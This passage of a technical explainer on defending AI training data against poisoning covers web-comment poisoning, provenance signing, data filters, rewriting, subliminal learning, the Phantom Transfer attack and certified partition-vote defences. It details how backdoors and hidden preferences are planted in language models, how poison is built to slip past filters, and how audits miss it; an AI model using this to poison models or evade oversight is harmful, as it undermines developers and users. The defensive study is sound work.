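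Software could post either number of comments if nothing blocked it. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites, for good ethical reasons, and saved pages don't show how many comments a spam filter or moderator would have blocked. Graf and colleagues also tested only one set of training-data filters, and commercial developers may use others.

Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the simulated attacker's comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the share that survived did not rise significantly. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a short comment survives probably depends mostly on the article above it. Advertisements are another way to put text on other people's pages, but none of the more than one million advertising slots in the saved pages contained an advertiser's text, because advertisements load separately when someone opens the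 page.

Graf and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, adding text that favoured one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without poison and 71.5% of the time when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. No gap remained after fine-tuning when the planted text had no labels marking question and answer, the format most like an ordinary comment. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that comments can reach a training set than that they can affect a finished assistant.

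Developers could remove comments while extracting text or filter them separately from the article. They could also compare crawls of the same page and treat text that appeared later as suspect. Removing all comments is simplest, but developers would lose honest advice and informal language along with the spam, and discussion forums consist almost entirely of comments.

*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests a different rule. It advises users of crawled data to look for consensus, for example by trusting a captioned picture only if it appears on many different websites. This would make poisoning harder for an attacker who buys expired domains. It would be less effective against an attacker who posts comments, because they already spread the same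 claim across thousands of sites. It would also exclude anything that only one site has published.

### What people have tried outside the laboratory

News reports of real poisoning campaigns often don't distinguish between publishing bad text, getting it into a training set and changing a model. The best-known campaign is run by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

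Those citations are evidence that the chatbots found the pages in a web search while answering. They don't show whether a model learned anything from the pages in training. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search switched off, and preferably compare the answers with those of a model trained before the pages existed.

A smaller case shows how easily people confuse poisoned training data with poisoned search results. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who put a made-up page on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating his claims. Despite the title, the chatbots probably found the page through search, because developers don't normally crawl, filter and train on a new page within a day.

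Other people poison data as a protest. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to pages of corrupted data. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) and SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describe the same method. There seems to be no public evidence that the pages have reached a training set or damaged a model.

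*Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes iocaine, a program that feeds invented nonsense to crawlers that burden a website, in the hope of making crawling unprofitable. Quality filters are supposed to remove such text, so much of it may never reach a model. But the crawler's owner still has to pay to download and filter it, which may be enough for the website owner.

Artists use Nightshade to alter pictures in ways that people hardly notice but that make the pictures harder for AI systems to learn from. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* lists the tool among those the movement uses but gives no measurements of its effect on any commercial model.

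All this is good evidence that several groups now want their text or pictures to damage models, but weak evidence that they have succeeded. Some of these groups object mainly to crawlers that take material without permission, so a developer who avoids sites that refuse crawlers would probably collect less poisoned data, though also less data overall.

### Contractors, suppliers and generated text

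Paid annotators and data suppliers are easier to control than strangers on the web, because the developer knows who they are and can choose how they work. Suppose 2 of the 100 annotators who label a company's preference data are dishonest and work together. If one person judges each pair of answers, those two decide 2% of the judgments, or 1,000 out of 50,000. If the company instead gives each pair to two randomly chosen annotators and keeps it only when they agree, the two dishonest annotators will be assigned the same pair in 2/100 × 1/99, or about 0.02%, of cases, which is about 10 pairs out of 50,000.

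A company can have a second annotator judge each pair of answers and discard the pairs on which the two annotators disagree. This works when the dishonest choice is visibly wrong, such as marking a harmful answer as the better one. It does little against clean-label examples, because an honest second annotator would approve them too. The company also pays for twice as many judgments and loses the pairs on which honest people disagree.

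NSA and its partners recommend that buyers of datasets and models strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the product is free of known compromised data. The word "known" makes the certificate much weaker, because a supplier who has never looked for poison can honestly sign it. The agencies also say that suppliers should ideally describe their filtering and provide test results, from which buyers would learn more. Buyers could also ask who wrote the data and whether the supplier kept records for each example.

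Synthetic data, which a model generates, can still contain poison written by strangers, because developers often make it by having a model rewrite web pages. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of poison in web pages and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, a trigger string in 6.7%, and claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%. The rewriting model could also be poisoned. A developer should therefore record which model produced each synthetic example and from which source text. If she records only that her own software made the example, she won't be able to trace a false claim to the web page it came from.

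### What a signed record proves

Such records are called provenance, and they are useful only if nobody can quietly change them. The washing-machine company could number its 12,000 training examples and calculate a hash for each:

> hᵢ = H(exampleᵢ, sourceᵢ, timeᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

A company can hash each training example together with the previous example's hash, then sign the last hash with a secret key. If someone later alters example 4,000 of 12,000, its hash and the 8,000 after it change, so the last hash no longer matches the signed value. NSA and its partners recommend a signed record of this kind to which people can only add entries. They advise developers to check the database's certificate before each training run, and to stop and investigate if the check fails.

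A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed this exact content. Checking signatures would expose an employee without the key who rewrote stored answers, or a new domain owner who couldn't sign as the old one did. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the content is true or that its author meant well. The agencies make the same point about content credentials, which are signed records attached to a picture or other media file. The repair-shop owner on the company's forum wrote his sixty answers himself, so their signatures would be valid. A website owner's signature on an article also wouldn't help much if it covered the comments that strangers had left underneath.

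The records become more useful once the company suspects poisoning. If the assistant keeps recommending one repair shop, the company can look up which accounts wrote the answers that mention the shop, find everything else those accounts posted, and retrain without any of their posts. Without the records, it would have to judge each answer by its text alone. An attacker can make the search harder by using many accounts, so the company also needs a way to tell whether different accounts belong to the same person.

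### Official guidance and the law

The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners gives recommendations rather than legal requirements. Besides the hashes, signatures and certificates, the agencies ask organizations to examine data before taking it in and to protect it from tampering afterwards. They admit that they can't prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data, because researchers are still working on them. They say an organization that can't afford to check web-crawled data properly should not use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. Taken literally, this advice would rule out web-crawled data for many small companies.

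Two pieces of the advice are weaker than they sound. One is to add enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but this hardly helped against rare triggers in later experiments by Souly and colleagues. The other is that abrupt changes in a system's performance suggest an attack, while gradual ones suggest ordinary drift. This could help detect an availability attack, but not a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

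Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. It doesn't prescribe a method or specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand. These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An assistant that answers questions about washing machines probably falls into neither group.

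## Filtering and rewriting training data

A signed record can't show that a stranger's text is safe to train on, and strangers wrote most of the text in a web crawl. The developer can still inspect the examples before training and delete or rewrite any that look suspicious, which researchers call a data-level defence. Each such defence relies on some assumption about the poisoned examples, and an attacker can try to make examples that violate it.

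### Filters that read the text

The simplest filter counts words. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, describe a version that compares the suspect data with a reference dataset:

> ratio(w) = f(w in suspect data) / (f(w in reference data) + 1/N)

The term f is the share of all words that are w, and N is the size of the reference data. The term 1/N prevents a division by zero when the reference data doesn't contain the word. The filter removes every example that contains a word whose ratio is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the developer runs the filter on other clean data and picks the lowest threshold that removes at most 5% of it.

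The washing-machine company could use its 9,000 staff answers, say 900,000 words, as the reference for its 3,000 forum answers, say 300,000 words. Suppose the repair firm's name occurs 60 times on the forum and never in the staff answers. Its ratio is (60 / 300,000) / (1 / 900,000) = 180, while a word like "bearing", which both groups use about equally often, scores close to 1. The filter would therefore catch the attacker's answers. But if 90 honest customers wrote "cheers" and no employee did, "cheers" would score 270, and the filter would delete those customers' answers. The filter might also miss a firm whose name consists of ordinary words.

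A perplexity check uses a language model to remove examples whose tokens are unusually hard to predict, and it needs no reference dataset. If a document has 1,000 ordinary tokens and a perplexity of 20, appending 400 random tokens that each have a predicted probability of 1 in 50,000 raises its perplexity to about 187, so the gibberish poison in the pretraining experiments would stand out. But adding one token with a probability of one in a million to 99 ordinary tokens raises the perplexity only from 20 to 22. To catch a short trigger, the filter would have to score words one at a time, and it would then also flag misspellings, foreign names and part numbers. Poison in fluent prose, such as the stated rules that worked best against agents, wouldn't raise the perplexity.

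A language model can also judge the meaning of the text. In the version by Draganov and colleagues, GPT-5.1-mini first reads up to 1,000 randomly chosen examples and describes any theme that someone might have planted. It then reads every example and flags those that fit the description. The first stage works only if the sample contains some poison. A sample of 1,000 from the company's 12,000 answers would include about five of the attacker's sixty, but a sample of the same size from a billion web documents, 250 of them poisoned, would almost certainly include none.

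The word filter and the judge both caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was an invented word. The word filter flagged none of the clean examples, while the judge flagged 6% of them. A subtler dataset plants a backdoor through answers about Israeli dishes. The word filter caught none of the poisoned examples in it, even with a clean version to compare against, but a judge that was told how the attack worked caught them all.

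Knowing how an attack works seems to help a filter a great deal. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two attacks by Davies and colleagues from 2025, in which a model learns to convey the answer to a multiple-choice question through a harmless choice of words, such as which flower it names. No single example looks bad, but GPT-5 removed all 1,035 examples of each attack and none of the 1,035 clean ones. It had the full code for the attacks, which a real defender wouldn't have.

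### Filters that use a model's internal features

Other filters examine how a trained network represents the examples rather than what the examples look like. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed one of the first, activation clustering. The developer trains a network on the untrusted data and records the numbers in its last hidden layer for each example. A genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the attacker's sticker both get the label "speed limit", but their numbers should differ because the network recognizes a speed-limit sign in the first picture and a stop sign plus a sticker in the second. For each label, the method compresses the numbers into fewer dimensions and splits the examples into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together. If an attacker has poisoned some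 of the examples with that label, one group should contain them.

According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), k-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison. The developer therefore needs a second test, such as the silhouette score, which is high when two groups are well separated. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* computed this score for sets of clean pictures and for sets that included pictures with triggers. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggers. This was a hard test because the networks had picked up the triggers without any attacker. But the 2021 overview reports that pictures with a planted trigger also don't separate well from clean ones when the trigger is a single changed pixel.

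Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced, replace the two groups with a score for each example. The developer again trains a network on the untrusted data and takes the features h of all examples with one label. She subtracts their mean, finds the direction v along which the centred features vary most, and computes

> score of example j = ((hⱼ − mean of h) · v)²

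The product with v, called the projection, measures how far the example lies from the mean in that direction. She then removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose a network reduces each picture to two features, and eight pictures have the label "speed limit". Two of them, G and H, are stop signs with stickers. The mean of the eight feature vectors is (20, 20), and the direction of greatest variance is (0.6, 0.8).

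| Picture | Features | Minus the mean | Projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (14, 12) | (−6, −8) | −10 | 100 |
| B | (20, 20) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (21, 13) | (1, −7) | −5 | 25 |
| D | (13, 19) | (−7, −1) | −5 | 25 |
| E | (25, 10) | (5, −10) | −5 | 25 |
| F | (9, 22) | (−11, 2) | −5 | 25 |
| G (poisoned) | (33, 29) | (13, 9) | 15 | 225 |
| H (poisoned) | (25, 35) | (5, 15) | 15 | 225 |

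The scores average about 81. Along the direction at right angles, the average would be only 37.5, which confirms that (0.6, 0.8) is the direction of greatest variance. Removing the two pictures with the highest scores removes all the poison and no clean pictures. But the developer doesn't know that two pictures are poisoned. If she removes three to be safe, she also loses A, which is clean, and if she removes only one, a poisoned picture stays in the data.

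Squaring the projection matters because the calculation could equally well return the opposite direction, (−0.6, −0.8). G and H would then have the lowest projections, but their squared projections would not change. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes a version that doesn't square the projections and flags only examples far above the mean. This version could miss the poison if the calculation returns the opposite direction.

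On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per label, Tran and colleagues found that as few as 250 poisoned pictures could make a network misclassify more than 90% of test pictures containing the trigger. Their filter removed many, and often all, of the poisoned pictures. After retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

The filter relies on the poison causing more variation within a class than anything else does. If half the speed-limit signs were photographed at night, the direction of greatest variance might separate night from day, and the filter would discard clean pictures. A backdoor can also leave a much weaker trace. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on correctly labelled poison that doesn't visibly contain the trigger. Each pair of classes had 100 poisoned pictures, and the filter could flag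 135. It found none of the poisoned pictures in most pairs and about half in one, even though the experimenters specified which class to search.

Both methods work through the data one label at a time. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to code models in the same way. The text used to pretrain a language model has no such labels, so a developer would have to group it another way or treat it all as one class. Treating it as one class adds many more sources of variation unrelated to poisoning.

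### Poison designed to pass the filter

An attacker who knows the filter can account for it in the two-level problem at the start. He still chooses at most k examples to do the most damage after training, but every example must now pass the filter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three ways to find approximate solutions. Its attacks place the poisoned examples close together, so they resemble an ordinary group and a filter that looks for isolated points doesn't flag them.

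"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" describes attacks that got past filters based on nearest neighbours, on the training loss and on singular-value decomposition, the calculation behind spectral signatures. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The same filters stopped earlier attacks that weren't designed to evade them. A filter's success against old attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who has studied it.

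These were availability attacks on simple classifiers, and the attacker had to know a lot about the data and the defence. A stranger posting on a forum would find the calculation much harder, but may not need it. For instance, the 2021 overview describes a nearest-neighbour defence against feature collision. In the earlier road-sign example, this defence would remove the poisoned speed-limit picture at 6.9 because its label differs from those of its neighbours, the stop signs at 7.5 and 8. But if the attacker contributes five such pictures, they become each other's neighbours, so their labels match and the defence may keep them.

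A developer can also train a detector on examples of known poisoning attacks. Gupta and Passerone did this for images, using labelled examples of three attacks, and tested twenty versions on 176,200 images from three datasets. Their design lets developers add a detector for each new attack, but only after someone has discovered the attack and collected examples of it.

### Rewriting every example

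A developer can have a language model rewrite every training example instead of deciding which ones to delete. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, May 2026) proposed a method called open-book benign rewriting. For each training example, the method searches a trusted collection for the three examples closest in meaning. It gives these to a rewriting model, along with the training example and an instruction to rephrase it without malicious content. The developer then fine-tunes only on the rewritten examples. The instruction describes every training example as tampered with by an attacker, whether or not it was, so the method doesn't have to detect poison.

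Halloran and Bhatt tested it on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They planted five backdoors, whose triggers included an invented word, a statement of the year, and several phrases at once. Each fine-tuning set had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. They counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse a harmful request that contained the trigger.

The table gives the average over all five backdoors and four models, the range of the models' averages, and the total running time for one backdoor on the 8-billion-parameter model. Three of the comparison methods also rewrite the data, but without the trusted examples. The other four are applied later. CROW changes the fine-tuning procedure, CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens while the model answers, quantization stores the parameters less precisely, and the last tries different settings for choosing each token.

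| Defence | Average success rate | Range across models | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 68.7–84.2% | 4.7 |
| Open-book rewriting | 30.7% | 16.5–44.6% | 6.5 |
| Same instruction, no trusted examples | 40.2% | 28.5–50.8% | 5.3 |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 29.1–50.3% | 6.4 |
| Dynamic prompt rewriting | 42.9% | 28.4–54.4% | 6.0 |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 14.7–65.5% | 33.7 |
| Changed token selection | 67.1% | 53.3–81.9% | 6.1 |
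| CROW | 68.6% | 63.2–76.1% | 9.2 |
| Quantization | 71.5% | 58.8–80.4% | 4.7 |

Plain paraphrasing accounts for most of the improvement, lowering the average by 34 percentage points, and the trusted examples lower it by roughly another ten. Rewriting the 800 examples took 1.1 minutes, so the company's 12,000 answers would take about 17 minutes on the same processor if they were equally long. The developer rewrites the data only once, whereas CleanGen slows down every answer the model gives.

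A success rate of 30.7% is still high. Some of it may not come from the backdoors, since the two Qwen models complied with 20% and 27% of a different set of harmful requests before any attack. The test was also severe, because each dataset contained 400 poisoned examples. If the rewriter had missed one in eight, 50 would have remained, which is about as many as other experiments used to plant simple backdoors.

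Halloran and Bhatt also tried an attack without a trigger, in which 100 harmful examples out of 5,000 weaken a model's refusals in general. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before the attack and 72.0% after it. Open-book rewriting cut this to 33.4%, while plain paraphrasing left it at 73.3%. The trusted examples clearly helped here. Plain paraphrasing may not have helped because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful answer is still harmful.

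Rewriting can also damage clean data. When Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the four models on a rewritten version of a clean dataset, the models did as well or slightly better, on average, on seven standard benchmarks. But those benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, so a company that rewrites its repair advice would have to check separately that the part numbers are still right.

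Halloran and Bhatt prove that adding trusted examples makes a benign rewrite more likely. Their proof treats the rewriter as if it first classified its input as benign (B) or malicious (M) and then wrote accordingly. By Bayes' rule,

> odds of B with examples = [P(examples | B) / P(examples | M)] × odds of B without examples

They assume that the fraction is greater than 1, because the examples come from a benign collection. If the odds were even and the fraction were 1.5, the probability of B would rise from 50% to 60%. If the fraction were 1.01, it would rise only to 50.2%, and the theorem would still hold. So the proof gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It also assumes that the examples affect the rewriter only through this one classification, and that nobody has poisoned the trusted collection.

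A second theorem extends the result to the rewritten text. It requires the rewriter to produce benign text strictly more often after classifying its input as benign, while the paper assumes only "at least as often". This gap is easy to fix. More importantly, both theorems apply to examples one at a time, so they don't cover harm that comes from many benign examples together.

### Subliminal learning

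In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect that produces this kind of harm, which they called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it write unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student of a teacher told to love cats sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, although the numbers never mentioned cats.

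One explanation involves steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal numbers. Shifting the numbers along one of these directions makes the model show some trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's instruction acts like such a shift, slightly changing everything the teacher writes, and that a student that learns to imitate the writing ends up with a similar shift. As evidence, they could predict which animal preferences would transfer by applying the teacher's vector directly and measuring how well it induced each preference.

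Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. In the early experiments, it worked mainly when teacher and student were copies of the same model. Blank and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from an OLMo teacher and found no transfer. For example, the student named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before training. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that teacher and student do not need to share their starting parameters, training data, size or design, although a trait may pass from one model to another but not in the other direction.

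The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used teachers to paraphrase existing text and strictly checked that the meaning stayed the same. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. However, the teacher and student were the same model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on tasks can also transfer, but only under fairly specific conditions.

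### Phantom Transfer

In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues published a poisoning attack that uses this effect and works between different models. They had a teacher model, either Gemma-3 or GPT-4.1, answer the requests in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset of 52,000 requests. They told the teacher to answer as briefly as possible and secretly instructed it to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom. Then they removed every answer that seemed related to the target, using about 100 search patterns per target and a language-model judge that rated each answer three times. The remaining answers look harmless. One names Madrid as the capital of Spain, and another lists things to take on a camping trip.

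They fine-tuned four student models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, for each of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. They then asked each student about 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. Students named it in 51% of answers on average when Gemma-3 had written the data and in 37% when GPT-4.1 had, compared with less than 1% after training on clean data. The attack also worked on three other students, with success rates between 6% and 96%.

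Draganov and colleagues then applied eleven data-level defences to the Gemma-3 datasets before training. They tested five of these defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini, so the table lists that student's results separately. The percentages are averages over the four targets.

| Defence | All four students | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 63% |
| Random removal of 10% | 56% | 60% |
| Word frequency | 52% | 63% |
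| Word frequency, compared with a clean version of the data | 53% | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 53% | 54% |
| Language-model judge that knows the attack | 48% | 50% |
| Paraphrase of every answer by another model | 36% | 33% |
| Activation clustering | not tested | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | not tested | 63% |
| SPECTRE, a more robust relative of spectral signatures | not tested | 58% |
| Isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest | not tested | 57% |
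| Classifier trained on real examples of the poison | not tested | 32% |

One of the eleven, random removal, is a baseline that isn't expected to work. The average was slightly higher with it than with no defence, which shows that differences of about five points can be due to chance. By that standard, the word filters had no effect. Paraphrasing helped, but the model still named the attacker's target in a third of its answers. The classifier eliminated the pro-Stalin attack but failed against the other three.

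The judge flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, even when it was told about the attack. The rate was low partly because the attackers had already used the same model, with similar instructions, to discard examples it flagged as suspicious. A real attacker could do this too, so the test is fair, but it doesn't show that every judge would do as badly. The experiment is also weak evidence against activation clustering and spectral signatures. Their inventors applied them to the features of a network trained on the poisoned data, where the backdoor leaves traces, but Draganov and colleagues used features from a general-purpose sentence encoder that had not been trained on that data.

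### What audits of the poisoned models found

Draganov and colleagues also examined some of the finished models. They put direct questions, such as "What's your favourite thing?", to models with a planted liking for Reagan, and had GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of all four poisoned student models, and in 30% of those of an unpoisoned Gemma-3. But it rarely identified the problem. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of the evaluations of the poisoned GPT-4.1, 30% of those of the poisoned Gemma-3, and none of those of the other two.

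Petri, a program in which one language model questions another, did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one. With its standard instructions, it scored the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the clean model 6.4. Another test, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", gave mixed results. This second test requires access that OpenAI doesn't offer for GPT-4.1.

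Draganov and colleagues repeated the audits on a backdoored version of the attack, in which the students favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. Petri again failed to distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one, and the other two methods did much worse than before. Under direct questioning, GPT-5 found something suspicious in 80% of the evaluations of Gemma-3, 0% to 20% of those of the other three students, and 10% of those of the clean model, but it never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

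An unpoisoned Gemma-3 is a poor control for three of the student models, because a judge can rate different models differently even when none is poisoned. The audits show that simple questions can reveal an open preference and that a trigger can hide it, but the exact rates are not very reliable.

### When Phantom Transfer fails

The datasets in the main experiments consisted entirely of poison. In a separate test with Gemma-3, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors with a rare trigger. The difference would make sense if each poisoned example in this attack changes the model slightly and clean examples counteract that change, since clean examples have no effect on a trigger they don't contain. Clean data therefore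 protects against this attack if the developer has enough of it and can trust it.

The poisoning also had a larger effect when the requests were more open-ended and so constrained the teacher's answers less. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as requests for a story, more than half of the student's answers named Catholicism. With the same number of poisoned answers to moderately open-ended requests, the figure stayed below 20%.

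An attacker can't rely on the method for every target, either. Draganov and colleagues tried it for 30 public figures on three sizes of Gemma-3. The success rate rose by at least 10 percentage points for 11 of the 30 in the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, and for 6 in each of the two smaller ones. It rose by 46 points for Marie Curie in the largest model and not at all for George Orwell.

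All the main experiments planted a liking for something, which is much simpler than getting an agent to run a command. It is also unclear why the attack works. When Draganov and colleagues produced the data with a steering vector instead of an instruction, the text praised the target openly, but in most settings student models named the target or something similar in less than 20% of answers. They call this result confusing, and it fits badly with the explanation by Blank and colleagues. Nor is it clear how much the attack depends on LoRA, which trains only some added parameters. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the original effect to it, and Draganov and colleagues used LoRA for Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results with GPT-4.1 don't show whether the attack works without LoRA.

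### Why rewriting stops some poison and not other poison

Paraphrasing reduced the attack success rate in both studies, from 74.6% to 41.0% for the five backdoors and from 51% to 36% for Phantom Transfer. Rewriting still seems to work in one study and fail in the other, because the rewriter has to remove different things. The backdoors depend on a link between a particular phrase and a harmful answer. A rewriter can break that link by dropping the phrase or making the answer harmless, and both the phrase and the harmful answer are easy to recognize.

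A Phantom Transfer dataset contains nothing for a rewriter to correct. The signal probably consists of slight tendencies in the teacher's wording, tone and selection of content, and a good paraphrase keeps most of the content. A rewriter could remove more of the signal by changing the content, but that would also destroy the data's value for training. Open-book rewriting might do better than plain paraphrasing because the trusted examples pull the text towards another style. Neither study tested open-book rewriting on Phantom Transfer data, and Halloran and Bhatt leave subtle patterns without explicit triggers to future work.

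The repair-shop owner's answers fall between these cases. They contain an explicit signal, the firm's name, but a rewriter that looks for malicious content is unlikely to delete a recommendation for a repair shop. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, most of the planted claims about rival companies likewise survived a paraphrase. The company filtering the data would do better with its own rule, such as removing every business name that isn't on its approved list.

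### Judging a whole dataset

Deleting examples one by one can't work well if each example carries almost no evidence of poisoning. Suppose clean writers use a certain kind of phrase in 50% of their answers, and a teacher with a secret preference uses it in 53%. Someone guessing from a single answer which of the two wrote it will be right at most 51.5% of the time. In 10,000 answers, however, the phrase should appear in about 5,000 if the data is clean and 5,300 if it isn't. Chance would typically move the count by about 50, so the difference is unmistakable.

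The classifier in the Phantom Transfer experiments shows that such evidence exists. It sorted examples into five classes, one clean and four poisoned, with 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. That is too inaccurate for cleaning a dataset, but over thousands of examples it would easily distinguish a poisoned dataset from a clean one. However, the classifier had been trained on the same poison it had to detect.

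Without such examples, a defender doesn't know which of a text's many features to count. Two unpoisoned datasets can also easily differ by more than three percentage points in some choice of words because different people wrote them, and a statistical test would then detect a real difference that has nothing to do with poison. The defender needs to know whether training on the dataset would change the model in ways that its stated purpose doesn't explain.

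Research on this question has only begun. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) finds that data attribution can't do this reliably. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a more promising method, which needs no labelled examples of poison, and reports that it identified and prevented the transfer of traits without making the student worse at its task. The datasets for the paper's eight new tasks came from teachers built on the same model as the students, so results on those tasks don't show whether the method would stop an attack between different models.

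A convincing test of such a method would use datasets from many honest writers alongside the poisoned ones, with targets that the method's designers don't know. It would also include mixtures in which only a tenth or a hundredth of the examples are poisoned. If only a tenth of the answers in the toy case came from the biased teacher, the expected count would fall from 5,300 to 5,030, which could easily occur by chance. The defender would need a hundred times as many answers to reach the same certainty as before.

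## Training methods that limit what poisoned examples can do

Some poison will probably get past any filter, as most of the Phantom Transfer examples did, so a developer can also train in a way that limits what a few poisoned examples can do. Some of these methods are certified defences, which come with a proof that a given output will stay the same unless the number of poisoned examples exceeds a stated limit. The proof holds whatever the examples contain, so an attacker can't get around it by disguising them and would have to supply more than the limit.

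### One model for each part of the data

The best-known certified defence is deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). The developer uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of k parts. She trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every input. The hash depends only on the example, so adding a new one doesn't move any others to a different part. She also sorts the examples within each part and fixes the random seed, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

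An attacker who inserts one example therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst, which is that he controls that vote completely. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, he does best by taking a vote from the winner and giving it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. So the answer is safe against r inserted examples if

> 2r ≤ n₁ − n₂,

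or 2r < n₁ − n₂ if ties go to the runner-up. Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph of a road sign, with 32 votes for "stop", 11 for "speed limit" and 7 for other signs:

| Poisoned examples | Votes for "stop" | Votes for "speed limit" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 11 | stop |
| 5 | 27 | 16 | stop |
| 10 | 22 | 21 | stop |
| 11 | 21 | 22 | speed limit |

The vote tolerates 10 poisoned examples. Deleting an example also affects only one part. Altering one counts as two changes, because the new version can have a different hash and end up in another part.

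The developer can work out the guarantee without clean data. She trains on the data she has, including any poisoned examples, and counts the votes. If the winning answer leads by 21 votes, removing any ten examples wouldn't change it, so ten poisoned examples can't be responsible for it.

The guarantee also covers backdoors. If an input contains a trigger, models trained without the poison would have given the same answer. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this helps only if the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

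Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of pictures. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test pictures were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Training pictures | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
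| 39,209 road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

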